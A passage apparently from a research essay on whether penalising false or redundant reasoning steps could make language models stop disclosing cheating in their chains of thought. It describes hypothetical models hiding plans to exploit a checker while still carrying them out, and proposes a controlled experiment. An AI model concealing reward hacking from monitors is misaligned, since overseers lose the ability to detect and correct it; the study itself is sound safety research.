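In the simplest cases, a model has less incentive to hide a calculation error than a plan to cheat. It can stop mentioning the plan, still carry it out and collect the reward. But if it stops writing "four groups at £2 each cost £12" and still makes that error, it will probably give the wrong answer, so it gains little. Correcting the calculation satisfies both the PRM and the answer check.

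The cases look more alike when the answer doesn't depend on the written steps. Miracle Steps are an example, since a reader can tell from the sudden jump that something other than the written argument produced the result. If a penalty taught the model to fill that gap with a valid derivation when it had actually remembered the answer, the reader would lose that clue.

A penalty for unnecessary steps could also remove signs of bad intent from a model's reasoning, even if nobody designed it to target them. Suppose the model writes, "The checker reads only the last line, so I can skip the division." The sentence is true, and deleting it doesn't affect the answer or leave a new gap in the argument. It is therefore unnecessary by the definition used here, even though it would be the most useful step for a monitor to see.

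The existing experiments cover only parts of this question. *CoT Monitoring* concerns bad intentions. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* tested length rewards, not penalties on individual steps. FSPO, the two methods named FaithRL, and Chart-RVR target false or unsupported claims, but their main results measure accuracy and grounding.

No controlled study appears to have tested whether penalising false or redundant reasoning steps makes a model less likely to disclose cheating. Researchers could train copies of a model with and without the penalty, give each opportunities to cheat, and compare how often they disclose it in their chains of thought when they do cheat.
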